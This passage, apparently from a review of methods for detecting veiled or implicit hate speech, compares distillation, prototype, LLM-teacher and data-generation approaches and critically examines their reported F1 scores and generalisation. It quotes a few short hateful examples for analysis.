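The researchers calculated the degree of explicitness for the 16,000 training tweets in East-Asian Prejudice, added those with the lowest values, with their labels, to the Wikipedia training set, and retrained the classifier. They compared this with the usual approach of adding the posts on which the classifier is least confident. They tried adding between 1,000 and 6,000 posts with each method. This table shows the best run for each method and the result of adding all the tweets.

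| Posts added | F1 on East-Asian Prejudice | F1 on COVID-HATE | F1 on Wikipedia Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 3,000 least explicit | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4,000 least confident | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| All 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.78 |

Training on the 3,000 least explicit posts more than doubled F1 on the new abuse without any loss on the old. At the prices used earlier, three annotators could label those posts for $360 to $1,800, compared with $1,920 to $9,600 for all 16,000.

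The advantage over the other methods is less certain. The researchers chose the best number of posts using the same East-Asian Prejudice test set on which they report results, which makes both selection methods look better than they are. On COVID-HATE, which they did not use to choose the number, all three ways of adding posts scored within two points of one another. The researchers also did not compare their selection with 3,000 random posts or with the 3,000 posts that had the lowest abuse scores, which would have shown whether the concept vectors were needed.

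Surprisingly, 3,000 posts worked better than a set of 16,000 that included them. The amount of new data can't be the problem, because a classifier trained on the East-Asian Prejudice tweets alone scored 0.74. The problem was combining those tweets with the Wikipedia comments.

The probable reason is that the two datasets use different definitions of harmless text. The researchers point out this conflict, though they use it only to explain why the two selection methods differ in precision and recall. In Wikipedia Toxicity, the normal class contains neutral or friendly comments, and rude ones are toxic. In East-Asian Prejudice, a rude tweet can still be labelled neutral, as long as it isn't hostile to East Asia. Vidgen and colleagues mention that neutral tweets may even be misogynistic. Merging the two sets therefore trains a classifier on contradictory labels, because the same insult to a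 woman is toxic in a Wikipedia comment but neutral in a pandemic tweet.

Choosing the least explicit posts avoids most of this conflict. The harmless tweets selected this way already looked harmless to the Wikipedia classifier, so their labels agree with what it has learned. The hostile tweets are ones the classifier missed, so it learns the most from them. A hostile tweet scored at 0.02, for example, has a cross-entropy loss of 3.9. Selecting by low confidence brings in more tweets whose "harmless" labels contradict the Wikipedia definition, which helps the classifier adapt to the new definition but makes it less accurate on the old one. Consistent with this explanation, the classifier trained with the least explicit posts caught many more hostile tweets than the one trained with low-confidence posts, with slightly lower precision.

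If this explanation is right, the result mainly shows the risk of merging datasets that use different definitions. A platform that labels old and new posts under one policy would not have this conflict, so adding all the data might work best.

The method would also work poorly when the new abuse is rare. About one in five of the tweets it chose from was hostile, because Vidgen and colleagues had searched for hostile hashtags. Bing He and colleagues collected 206 million tweets by keyword and estimate that even among these, only about 0.6% were hateful. At that rate, 3,000 tweets chosen at random would include about 20 hateful ones. The method could find even fewer, since hostile tweets tended to score slightly higher than harmless ones even with the Wikipedia classifier. By contrast, the influence-based search described earlier ranks veiled offences above most harmless posts.

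### Passing a concept from teacher to student

Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024), in *KTCR*, address the same problem with a second, larger model, the teacher. They train the teacher on implied abuse, then try to shape the student's internal representation so that the student treats the concept as the teacher does.

The technique comes from Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, who developed it for images. A small image classifier may have a poor grasp of a concept because it has seen too few examples, so they take the concept from a large model that has seen many more. It works in four steps:

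1. Run the concept's examples, and some examples without the concept, through both models. The two models represent them with different lists of numbers, often of different lengths, so the lists can't be compared directly. A small network called an autoencoder learns to translate. Its encoder turns the teacher's activations into numbers close to the student's, and its decoder turns them back, so that little of the teacher's information is lost on the way.
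2. Find the concept activation vector v among the translated teacher activations. It is now a direction in the student's space, but it comes from the teacher's understanding of the concept.
3. Group the student's activations for each class into K clusters. The cluster centres P₁ to P_K are the class's prototypes, or typical members.
4. Continue training the student with an extra term in its loss that depends on v.

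The prototypes are needed because labels exist only for the student's final output, and the concept may matter more in an earlier layer. The prototype loss gives that layer a target of its own. For an example with activations f(x), it is the average squared distance from the prototypes of its class:

L_p = (1/K) Σₖ ‖f(x) − Pₖ‖²

The concept loss then measures how closely the gradient of this quantity lines up with the concept:

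L_C = |cos(∇L_p, v)|

For instance, if the gradient is (3, 4) and the concept direction is (1, 0), the cosine is 3/5, so L_C is 0.6. If the gradient is (0, 4), at right angles to the concept direction, L_C is 0, and a small move towards the concept does not change the prototype loss.

Training a model to reduce L_C therefore makes it less sensitive to the concept. Gupta and colleagues mostly want less sensitivity, for example to stop a network from recognising handwritten digits by their colour. To make a model more sensitive, they replace L_C with 1 − L_C, which is smallest when the gradient and the concept line up.

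Garg and colleagues want a student that is more sensitive to implied abuse, so they need the second form. However, their explanation of the concept loss is inconsistent about whether it makes the student more or less sensitive to the concept. If they added L_C itself, they would have trained the student to ignore the concept, and any improvement would have come from something else.

Because of the absolute value, even the correct form, 1 − L_C, is equally small whether the gradient points towards the concept or directly away from it. Minimising it makes the student sensitive to the concept but doesn't determine whether the concept should make an "abusive" label more or less likely. The student has to learn that from the labelled examples, and it has little to learn from if none of them show implied abuse labelled "abusive".

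### What the student learned

Garg and colleagues tested students trained directly on the new implied examples and students exposed to them only through the teacher. Direct training lowered the student's F1 on the Wikipedia comments to between 0.76 and 0.77, whereas adding the 3,000 least explicit posts had kept it at 0.82. This drop matters because preserving performance on those comments was the main attraction of that method.

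The students' performance on the new abuse is much less clear. For one configuration, which used 3,000 new posts, the text of *KTCR* gives an F1 of 0.72 on East-Asian Prejudice, but the results table gives 0.61.

It is also unclear which F1 Garg and colleagues report. They call it macro-F1, but they compare their results with the 2022 figures, which are for the abusive class alone. The two measures differ greatly here because harmless tweets are common and easy to classify. The Wikipedia classifier had a recall of 0.21 and a precision of 0.39 on 2,800 test tweets, 19% of them hostile, which means about 112 correct flags, 175 false alarms and 420 misses. Its F1 is 0.27 for hostile tweets and 0.88 for the rest, so its macro-F1 is about 0.57. By the same kind of estimate, the classifier trained with the 3,000 least explicit posts would have a macro-F1 of roughly 0.75.

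| Classifier | F1 for hostile tweets | Macro-F1 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| With the 3,000 least explicit posts | 0.61 | 0.75 |

If *KTCR*'s figures are macro-F1, as stated, both 0.61 and 0.72 are below the simpler method's score, and 0.61 is hardly better than not updating the classifier. If they are for hostile tweets alone, 0.61 equals the simpler method's score. The student beats the simpler method only if its figures are for hostile tweets and the correct figure is the 0.72 in the text, not the 0.61 in the table.

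Other discrepancies make the comparison even less reliable. The teacher is described as trained on explicit hate in a figure caption but on implicit hate in the text. *KTCR* also lists an F1 of 0.71 for the confidence-based method on the Wikipedia comments. The originally reported score was 0.79, and 0.71 was the method's score on COVID-HATE, so someone may have copied the wrong column.

Scores on the third dataset can't be compared with the earlier scores for COVID-HATE because the datasets differ in size and labels. Garg and colleagues describe the third dataset as having about 5,000 tweets, with labels that include "stigmatizing". COVID-HATE had 2,319 tweets in the 2022 tests, and He and colleagues' later version has 2,290 because they removed tweets on which the annotators disagreed. Neither version of COVID-HATE uses the "stigmatizing" label.

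### A concept or a list of hashtags

Several of the implicit tweets that Garg and colleagues present as successes contain a hostile hashtag. The student may have detected these tweets by their hashtags, in which case it learned new abusive terms but nothing about implication. The same doubt applies to the 2022 work, where the classifier caught a tweet whose author insisted on the name "wuhanvirus" only after retraining. That word alone could have been enough for the classifier to flag the tweet.

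Vidgen and colleagues anticipated this problem when they built East-Asian Prejudice. They feared that annotators would mark tweets as prejudiced just because of a hashtag. That would amount to a dictionary approach, and the resulting classifiers would fail wherever people used other hashtags. So they showed annotators placeholders instead of the original hashtags. For example, they replaced "#chinavirus" with a tag that showed only that the original was about East Asia and the virus. They also trained their own classifiers on the placeholders. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko evidently used the original text, since "chinavirus" is on their list of the dataset's most frequent words.

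Because the annotators could not see the original hashtags, the dataset shows how well each one predicts hostility.

| Hashtag | Tweets containing it | Share labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|
| #makechinapay | 25 | 72.0% |
| #blamechina | 38 | 60.5% |
| #boycottchina | 350 | 52.9% |
| #ccp | 850 | 46.5% |
| All tweets | 20,000 | 19.5% |

Tweets with these tags are two to four times as likely to be hostile as the average tweet, so learning the tags would help a classifier somewhat. But it would still be wrong about nearly half of the tweets with #boycottchina. Hashtags were even less useful on COVID-HATE, where a classifier that He and colleagues trained only on counts of their 42 collection keywords and hashtags caught 0.2% of the hateful tweets, while BERT caught 76%.

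A student that scored well on both datasets would therefore have to have learned more than a list of tags. The simplest check would be to replace the hashtags with Vidgen and colleagues' placeholders and test the student again. If it still caught the hostile tweets, it would have learned something about how people express hostility. Sarcastic tweets would be a good test, since Vidgen and colleagues' classifier missed one that apologised to China for bringing "some virus into your great country".

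A classifier for coded misogyny can likewise learn to recognize "roastie" from a few dozen posts and appear to have learned the concept, but it would still miss the joke about the missing letter in "woman". Researchers who define a concept by examples should therefore include many that share no distinctive words.

### Using class averages without a teacher

A more recent method also uses prototypes but needs no teacher or retraining. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) take an existing classifier and average its embeddings of some hateful posts to get one prototype, and of some harmless posts to get another. They then assign each new post to the closer prototype, measured by cosine similarity, as in the search with trusted samples described earlier.

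They tried this on Llama Guard, a small Meta model that checks text for unsafe content. Its macro-F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.70 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and from 0.53 to 0.62 on Latent Hatred. These runs used 500 examples per class, but in tests on other models 50 per class worked nearly as well, which is far less labelling than the 3,000 posts in the 2022 experiment.

Much of the gain probably comes, again, from a difference in definitions. Llama Guard's definition of "unsafe" differs from the corpus's definition of "offensive", and the averages came from the same corpus as the test posts, so they moved the boundary to where the corpus's annotators had put it. That is useful to a platform with its own policy, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at inferring what a post implies. The method can only use distinctions that the model's embeddings already contain.

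Averages from a different dataset sometimes worked too. When Proskurina and colleagues swapped averages between the two implicit datasets, BERT kept 97% of its F1, but OPT, a Meta model of similar size, kept only 64%. Incitement was the hardest kind of implicit hate to detect. Models trained on other datasets detected 40% to 58% of it and missed lines such as "White Alabama is counting on you."

Proskurina and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, building separate averages for each target group from hateful posts about the group and neutral posts that mention it. For women, this would mean comparing demeaning posts about women with ordinary ones, so that mentioning a woman would not count as evidence of abuse.

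### Two uses for a teacher

The teacher in *KTCR* is supposed to recognise implied abuse better than the student does, and any mistake it passes on is a defect. This is almost the opposite of Perspective's role in Han and Tsvetkov's work, where the student was useful because it copied the teacher's mistakes.

Another difference is that concept distillation needs the teacher's internal activations, while Han and Tsvetkov needed only Perspective's scores. A developer therefore can't use a closed model as the teacher if it returns only scores or text.

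A teacher of the second kind also needs labelled examples. Garg and colleagues' teacher had to learn about implied abuse from labelled posts before it could teach a student, and most developers lack such posts. The approach would make more sense with a teacher that had already learned about implied abuse from its general training.

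## Large language models as teachers

Large language models are an obvious choice of teacher because they can give a smaller classifier labels for existing posts, reasons for those labels, and new posts to learn from.

### Labels

A student model is trained to match its teacher's labels or, better, its probabilities. *ToXCL* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2024) applied this to implicit hate. Its teacher was RoBERTa-Large, an encoder with 354 million parameters. That is far smaller than today's large language models, but the procedure would be the same with a larger teacher.

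They wanted a small model that could both detect implicit hate and explain it. Earlier systems wrote the verdict and the explanation as one piece of text, which made detection worse. Hoang and colleagues separated the two jobs:

1. A language model called T5 guesses which group the post targets, and the system adds the guess to the post.
2. The encoder half of Flan-T5, a related Google model, estimates the probability that the post is toxic.
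3. If the encoder calls the post toxic, the decoder half writes an explanation. Otherwise it writes "none".
4. During training, the teacher scores the same posts, and an extra loss penalises the encoder for departing from the teacher's scores.

The extra loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the student gives a post a probability s of being toxic and the teacher gives it t, the loss is

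D = s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − t))

With s = 0.4 and t = 0.7, D is 0.19. If s rises to 0.6, D falls to 0.02. The student also trains on the human labels, so the teacher supplements them.

| Model | Macro-F1 on Latent Hatred | Macro-F1 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 writing verdict and explanation together | 0.656 | 0.884 |
| With a separate classifier | 0.737 | 0.892 |
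| With the guessed target group as well | 0.758 | 0.896 |
| With the teacher as well | 0.782 | 0.901 |
| Teacher | 0.795 | 0.912 |

On Latent Hatred, training with the teacher closed about two thirds of the gap between the student and the teacher, but separating the two tasks helped much more. An ordinary RoBERTa model of about the student's size, trained without a teacher or target groups, scored 0.772 and 0.900, so the whole system improved detection by at most one point.

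The explanations are also less reliable than the labels. One post insinuates that Black men rape white women. The student labeled it toxic, but its explanation was "White men are rapists", which reverses the target. Hoang and colleagues nevertheless describe this explanation as more accurate than the annotators' own.

Large language models can supply labels in the same way, and the German TikTok study described earlier found that such labels can train useful encoders. But users often get only a label, without the more informative probabilities. For instance, Tonneau and colleagues got a single yes-or-no answer per tweet from OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

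### Reasons

A label marks a post as offensive but doesn't give the student the reason, and even an implied statement can leave out several steps of the reasoning. One joke in the Social Bias Inference Corpus depends on two meanings of the word "dark" and on the history of cotton picking, but its implied statement mentions only slavery. *HARE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, to fill in the missing steps.

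Yang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate explanations in two ways. In the free version, it judged each training post and explained its judgement step by step. In the guided version, it also received the target group and implied statement that annotators had written, and explained how the post led to them. The researchers collected four explanations per post for the Social Bias Inference Corpus and eight for Latent Hatred. If GPT-3.5's judgement disagreed with the human label, they discarded the explanation and trained the student on the label alone.

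This table shows F1 for the offensive or hateful class, with Flan-T5-large as the student.

| Model | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, asked directly | 0.818 | 0.657 |
| GPT-3.5, asked to reason first | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Student, labels only | 0.828 | 0.729 |
| Student, labels and annotators' statements | 0.837 | 0.731 |
| Student, free explanations | 0.862 | 0.746 |
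| Student, guided explanations | 0.856 | 0.767 |

The student outperformed its teacher, but it would have done so even without explanations, because it had trained on thousands of human labels from the same datasets. GPT-3.5's explanations added 1.7 to 3.8 points over the labels-only row, a good return on the $40 that each version cost.

The student generates its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the verdict when the model is in use. Any benefit from the explanations comes from training, where learning to predict them presumably forces the model to represent more of the post's meaning. A site that needs only the verdict can therefore stop the model after the first few words to save time.

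Filtering out explanations with the wrong verdict still leaves those with the right verdict but a doubtful reason. One joke says that white people own pets because they can no longer own people. The annotators thought it implied that Black people are inferior. GPT-3.5 also called it offensive, but mainly because it "perpetuates a harmful stereotype about white people". Its verdict matches the label, so the filter would keep this explanation for training.

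Other researchers give the student the reasons as input. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) adds a large teacher's reason to each training message. Once the student is in use, it receives only the message, because running the teacher every time would defeat the purpose of a small model. The student may therefore learn to depend on reasons that it will not have in use.

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR-Hate*, trained a student on a record of the teacher's intermediate decisions. Their task is harder than detection. For each target in an English or Chinese text, the model has to name the target, copy out the phrase that attacks it and say whether the phrase is harmful. The teacher is a set of prompts for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2025:

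1. One prompt splits the text into passages, each about one target.
2. Three prompts judge each passage separately, as a victim, a moderator and a bystander who knows the local slang.
3. A scoring procedure groups similar answers and chooses between them, favouring answers that quote the passage and that at least two roles support. In difficult cases, another prompt reviews the choice.
4. A program reassembles the answers for the whole text.

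One Chinese text says that the people who accuse Henan people of stealing manhole covers are Beijingers. The moderator prompt produced the answer that Henan people were the target, because the text repeats an insult about them. The other two prompts produced the answer Beijingers, whom the text accuses of spreading the insult, and the teacher correctly chose that answer. The record of this decision shows a student an easy mistake and its correction, which a label alone would not do.

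The teacher produced 7,752 such records. Lyu and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter student on the 2,221 that passed their strictest checks, 1,590 of them Chinese and 631 English. Next, they trained it on a broader set of 3,194, first with the reasoning and then with only the final answers. They never used the human labels as the student's target answers.

| System | English average | Chinese average | English exact matches | Chinese exact matches |
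|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, asked directly | 29.6 | 29.8 | 11.1 | 7.7 |
| Teacher | 37.5 | 32.8 | 18.7 | 8.7 |
| Student | 37.3 | 33.7 | 18.5 | 8.3 |

On a 100-point scale, the student averaged 0.2 points below its teacher in English and 0.9 above it in Chinese. These averages combine several measures, some of which give credit for partly correct answers. The student probably also saves a lot of time, since the teacher took 499 minutes for what appear to be the 800 English test texts, or about 37 seconds each.

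However, the results do not show that the teacher's reasons helped the student, because Lyu and colleagues do not compare it with one trained only on the teacher's final answers, or with the same small model before training. The teacher's reasons were also less reliable than its answers. In a blind check of 60 Chinese passages, one reviewer accepted 71.7% of the final answers but only 58.3% of the bystander's explanations.

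### New examples

A teacher model can also write the training posts. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to write the 274,186 statements in *ToxiGen*, which cover 13 groups. About half of the statements are toxic. The set includes 10,535 toxic and 11,094 harmless statements about women. This balance is meant to stop classifiers from flagging a post just because it names a group, as classifiers trained on the Social Bias Inference Corpus can do.

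Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GPT-3 examples of the kind of statement they wanted and collected its output. For 14,174 of the statements, they also used a toxicity classifier to guide the generation, favouring words that were likely in context and that pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer. This produced toxic statements that the classifier tended to pass and harmless ones that it tended to flag. Both kinds are useful for training because they are examples of the classifier's errors.

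Of 792 statements checked, 90% could have passed for human writing, and annotators agreed that 94.5% of the toxic ones were hate speech. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three sets of human-written posts.

ToxiGen calls 98.2% of its statements implicit, meaning only that they contain no profanity or slurs. Ocampo and colleagues, who looked instead for an implied meaning, judged about half of their ToxiGen sample to be explicit. A student model trained on ToxiGen may therefore learn mostly to recognise open contempt expressed without profanity or slurs.

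Machine-written text can also have regularities that people do not notice. The toxic statements about women average 81 characters and the harmless ones 64, so a student could do somewhat better than chance from length alone. Safety training can also distort the examples. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* notes that models often refuse to write anything resembling hate speech, which leaves some kinds of abuse out of the training set.

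In *Explaining Matters*, Khan, Jhumka and Pergola (2025) used machine-written examples of sexism. The dataset they used, Explainable Detection of Online Sexism, sorts sexist posts into 11 categories, some of them very small. Support for mistreating individual women, for instance, has only 75 examples. They gave a language model an existing post, its category and the category's definition, and asked for variations with the same meaning. Each variation kept the original post's label. The definition was meant to keep the variations within the category, since neighbouring categories are easy to confuse.

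The method raised macro-F1 on the 11-category task by 4.1 points when combined with a vote among several models, so the definitions account for only part of the gain. On the simpler task of deciding whether a post is sexist, a different technique, which adds an analysis to posts that the classifier got wrong, gained 1.5 points. One such post, "Thank you for all the women who are still sensible", sounds like a compliment but implies that most women are not sensible.

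Copying a post's label to its generated variations is risky when the label is in dispute. The variations make up for a shortage of examples, but only people can settle what the examples mean. In the test set, all the annotators agreed on 33% of the posts with casual gendered slurs, but on only 7.6% of those with gender stereotypes and on none of the 18 backhanded compliments. If one annotator's doubtful reading becomes the label for a post, every variation repeats it, and the student model learns it as if it were a settled rule.

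### What the teacher knows

All three procedures depend on the teacher's judgement, and early language models judged implicit hate poorly. *Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and two open models from 2023, Llama 2 (7B) and Mixtral, on Latent Hatred, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and ToxiGen, using five prompt styles.

The two open models flagged far too many posts in the first two datasets. On Latent Hatred, Mixtral's recall exceeded its precision by 20 to 50 points, depending on the prompt. The models tended to flag any mention of a sensitive group or topic, whatever the post said about it. For example, "vandals target black women Maryland home" is a news report, but it uses words that are also common in hate speech. GPT-3.5 was more balanced. None of the models over-flagged as much on ToxiGen, whose harmless statements rarely mention a minority together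 with an upsetting topic. A student trained on ToxiGen would therefore probably have few examples of such posts to learn from.

The models' confidence was no more reliable. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. Zhang and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage, checking how often it repeated its answer under varied prompts, and reading the probability it assigned to the answer's first word or symbol. Each method's scores clustered in a narrow range, whether the dataset was easy or hard.

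The probabilities were the best of the three at separating right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one was 0.96 on ToxiGen but 0.67 on Latent Hatred; guessing would give 0.5. Mixtral's stated percentages were no better than guessing on any dataset, though the models may have copied percentages from the example answers in the prompt. Poor calibration matters for distillation because a teacher that is nearly always certain gives its student little information beyond the labels.

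In *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, Kim and Lee (2025) reduced over-flagging by Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model, without training it further. For each new post, their program finds eight labelled posts, preferably about the same group, and puts them in the prompt. If these match poorly and the model seems to have based its verdict on a phrase of one to three words, the program instead uses the posts with the most similar wording.

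On Latent Hatred, this raised macro-F1 from 0.695 with no examples to 0.768, while eight random examples raised it only to 0.705. Recall exceeded precision by 9.4 points, down from 17.6. But the much smaller Flan-T5 student from *HARE* had a higher F1 for hate in Kim and Lee's comparison, 0.767 against 0.727. The new method also missed "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which the model treated as a personal opinion.

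*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?*, from August 2026, describes a system that handles three kinds of post differently. A small BERT model sorts the posts and classifies those with an obvious meaning itself. For posts that allude to a particular group or event, a large model writes an explanation, and a small model classifies the post and explanation together. A large model classifies posts that depend on missing context, using written strategies that it revised after making mistakes on training posts.

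The large model for English was GPT-4, from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about current models. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the system was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for GPT-4 alone. Part of the system trains on the test posts, using its own guesses as labels, an advantage that GPT-4 alone did not have. Leaving the supposedly obvious posts to the small model saves time and money, but accuracy on the English ones rose from 81.6% to 88.8% when the researchers sent them to the large model too.

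One Chinese comment the system missed said that a woman who was promoted quickly "must really know how to communicate with male bosses". The small model had an explanation from DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model from 2024, but still classified the comment as harmless. The researchers attribute the error to the comment's positive workplace vocabulary.

### Newer models

The most recent test uses much stronger models, although it concerns hate speech in general. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, with "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers to a question. Every model received the dataset's definition of hate speech, and the scores are macro-F1.

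| Test set | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck (constructed test cases) | 0.976 | 0.974 | 0.960 |
| Dynamic (texts written to fool classifiers) | 0.897 | 0.858 | 0.826 |
| HateXplain (Twitter and Gab posts) | 0.776 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| MHS (YouTube, Reddit and Twitter comments) | 0.682 | 0.691 | 0.801 |

The large models handle deliberately tricky sentences very well, including threats, negations and counterspeech, but they agree with annotators much less on ordinary posts. DistilBERT, a small encoder distilled from BERT, scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on each of the three datasets it could train on and beat both large models on HateXplain and MHS.

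Large language models also still over-flag. Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts in HateXplain, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol had a recall of 78% and a precision of 64%. Some of these false alarms reflect a disputed boundary between offensive and hateful posts. HateXplain counts merely offensive posts as not hateful, but Sol labeled 42% of them hateful. Tonneau and colleagues found that on random tweets, where hate is rare, GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision.

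A trained student learns what a particular set of annotators counts as toxic, while a large model has to infer it from the prompt. Including the annotators' definition in the prompt does not reliably help. When Paschalides and colleagues tested seven smaller models on four datasets, adding each dataset's definition significantly improved agreement with the annotators in eight of 28 comparisons and worsened it in eight. One of the seven was CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model built to apply whatever policy it is given. It agreed less with the annotators on three of the four datasets when it had their definition, although *CoPE* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.91 on its developers' own test of hate speech, compared with 0.87 for GPT-4o.

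### Distilling or moderating directly

A platform can now check every post with a large model, so the clearest reason to train a distilled student is to cut costs. Paschalides and colleagues paid $1.18 per 1,000 texts for GPT-6 Sol, $0.12 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.03 for Jev, the best hosted decision model. Twitter users published 375 million public tweets on the day that Tonneau and colleagues studied. At those prices, checking them all would cost about $441,000 with Sol, $45,000 with Luna and $12,000 with Jev. A forum with 10,000 posts a day would pay about $12 a day to use Sol, which is hardly enough to justify training a student.

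Speed matters less than it used to. Sol took 1.4 seconds per text, Luna took 0.8 and the fastest small decision model took 0.05. A newspaper can hold a comment for a second or two before publishing it, but that delay would be more annoying in a live game chat.

Privacy is a reason to run a model on the platform's own computers, especially for private messages, but the model need not be distilled. Lyu and colleagues, for example, ran their 14-billion-parameter teacher on two consumer graphics cards. Distilling from a hosted teacher still requires sending it the training posts, so distillation reduces the exposure of users' messages but doesn't eliminate it.

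A student is easier to audit than a large hosted model. Its owner can freeze it, test it repeatedly and trace its errors to training posts with the influence methods described earlier, none of which is possible with a hosted model whose owner can change it. A large model can give reasons for a verdict, but those reasons may not be what produced it. Splitting a definition into separate questions at least records which condition decided the case, for example that a comment is abusive but does not target a group. Paschalides and colleagues found that this did not significantly improve either OpenAI model, and they warn against treating the answers as verified grounds for punishing a user.

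The main objection to distillation is that the student inherits the teacher's mistakes. In *DART* (2026), which concerns a different classification task, accuracy was 0.682 when the teacher explained correct labels and 0.641 when it explained labels it chose itself. Distillation also made the student's explanations more toxic. Human labels for even part of the training set would therefore be useful for correcting the teacher and measuring how often it is wrong.

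A student also loses context if it receives only the post, however good its teacher was. A large model can take in the conversation, the news story or an explanation of a new slang term along with the post. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) uses a language model to write the missing background. When a forum adopts a new code, someone has to retrain the student, but adding a line to the prompt may be enough for the large model.

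It probably makes sense for a large platform to use both a student and a large model. The student can score every post and pass some of them to the large model or a person. Tonneau and colleagues found that even classifiers that could not reliably separate hateful tweets from others ranked them well, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. Sending 5% of a day's tweets to Sol would cost about $22,000. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues sent Sol the texts on which a small model was least confident, and macro-F1 rose on all three datasets they tried.

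Veiled abuse is the hardest case for this arrangement, because the student may label a coded insult harmless with high confidence and never send it to the large model. A platform could also send the large model a random sample of the posts that the student confidently labeled harmless, and have people check what it flags. The sample would have to be large because veiled abuse is rare, but without it the platform would not know what the student was missing.

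## How well classifiers generalise beyond their training examples

A platform needs a classifier that catches veiled abuse unlike anything in its training data, but researchers usually test classifiers on easier examples, posts held back from the same collection they trained on. These posts come from the same sites and years as the training posts, and the same annotators labelled them, so a classifier can do well by learning the peculiarities of that collection.

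### Five tests, from easier to harder

A test can differ from the training data in five main ways, roughly in order of difficulty:

1. The posts are new but come from the same collection.
2. They come from another dataset, which other people gathered and labelled by other rules. This is a cross-dataset test.
3. They target a group that was absent or rare in training.
4. They are in another language.
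5. They use slang that appeared after training.

The order is approximate, and many tests change several of these things at once. The table shows how researchers tested the main methods for finding, relabelling, adding or transferring examples.

| Method | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Influence search and relabelling (Han and Tsvetkov) | New posts from the same collection |
| *ToXCL*'s student, trained on a teacher's probabilities | New posts from the same collections |
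| Machine-written variations of sexist posts (*Explaining Matters*) | New posts from the same collection |
| Student trained on a teacher's decisions (*SPAR-Hate*) | New texts in its two training languages |
| Adding the least explicit posts | New posts, and another dataset about the pandemic |
| Concept distillation (*KTCR*) | New posts, and another dataset about the pandemic |
| Relabelling with GPT-4o (Almohaimeed and colleagues) | Other datasets |
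| Class averages (*HatePrototypes*) | Other datasets |
| Explanations from GPT-3.5 (*HARE*) | New posts and another dataset |
| Machine-written statements (*ToxiGen*) | Other datasets, written by people |

All of these tests are of the first two kinds. Han and Tsvetkov's study is only of the first, because their test posts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, as did their training posts and probes. They did not test whether their retrained student would detect veiled offences from other sources.

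Many studies of hate speech detection give little attention to veiled abuse. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 studies published between 2017 and 2025. Only 30.4% of the studies fully addressed implicit hate, and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. A good average score in this literature may therefore be weak evidence that a classifier can detect coded insults.

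### What happens on another dataset

Most cross-dataset tests of implicit hate use Latent Hatred, the Social Bias Inference Corpus and DynaHate. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built DynaHate by having trained annotators write texts to trick a classifier. Four rounds of this produced about 40,000 entries, 54% of them hateful. About 15,000 are altered versions of other entries, and a small change in wording can reverse the correct label. A classifier that relies on topic words will do badly on such pairs.

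Kim, Park and Han (2022), in *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning*, trained BERT on each of the three datasets in turn and tested each trained model on all three. These are the macro-F1 scores.

| Trained on | Latent Hatred | Social Bias Inference Corpus | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 0.777 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.603 |
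| DynaHate | 0.660 | 0.663 | 0.788 |

Scores fell by at least 12.5 points whenever BERT was tested on a dataset it wasn't trained on. When trained on Latent Hatred, it did barely better on the Social Bias Inference Corpus and DynaHate than random guessing, which would score about 0.5. BERT generalised best when trained on DynaHate, perhaps because that dataset's altered pairs make topic words less useful for classification.

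Kim and colleagues' breakdown of the errors on the Social Bias Inference Corpus suggests that the classifier does not rank posts well and needs more than a different threshold. In one comparison, the classifier trained on Latent Hatred caught 47% of the offensive posts but also flagged 35% of the harmless ones. Flagging 35% of posts at random would have caught 35% of the offensive ones, so the classifier's recall was only 12 points better than chance.

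### How contrastive training works

Ordinary training only teaches a classifier to give each post the right label. Contrastive training also moves the embeddings so that texts that should be similar are close together and others are further apart. Contrastive methods differ mainly in which texts they treat as similar.

Kim and colleagues' method, ImpCon, pulls a hateful post towards its implied statement:

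1. Take a batch of labelled posts and give each one a partner. A hateful post's partner is its implied statement. A harmless post's partner is a copy in which synonyms replace 30% of the words.
2. Compute an embedding for every post and partner, and scale them all to the same length, so that the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity s.
3. For each text i with partner p, compute the contrastive loss from its similarity to every other text k in the batch:

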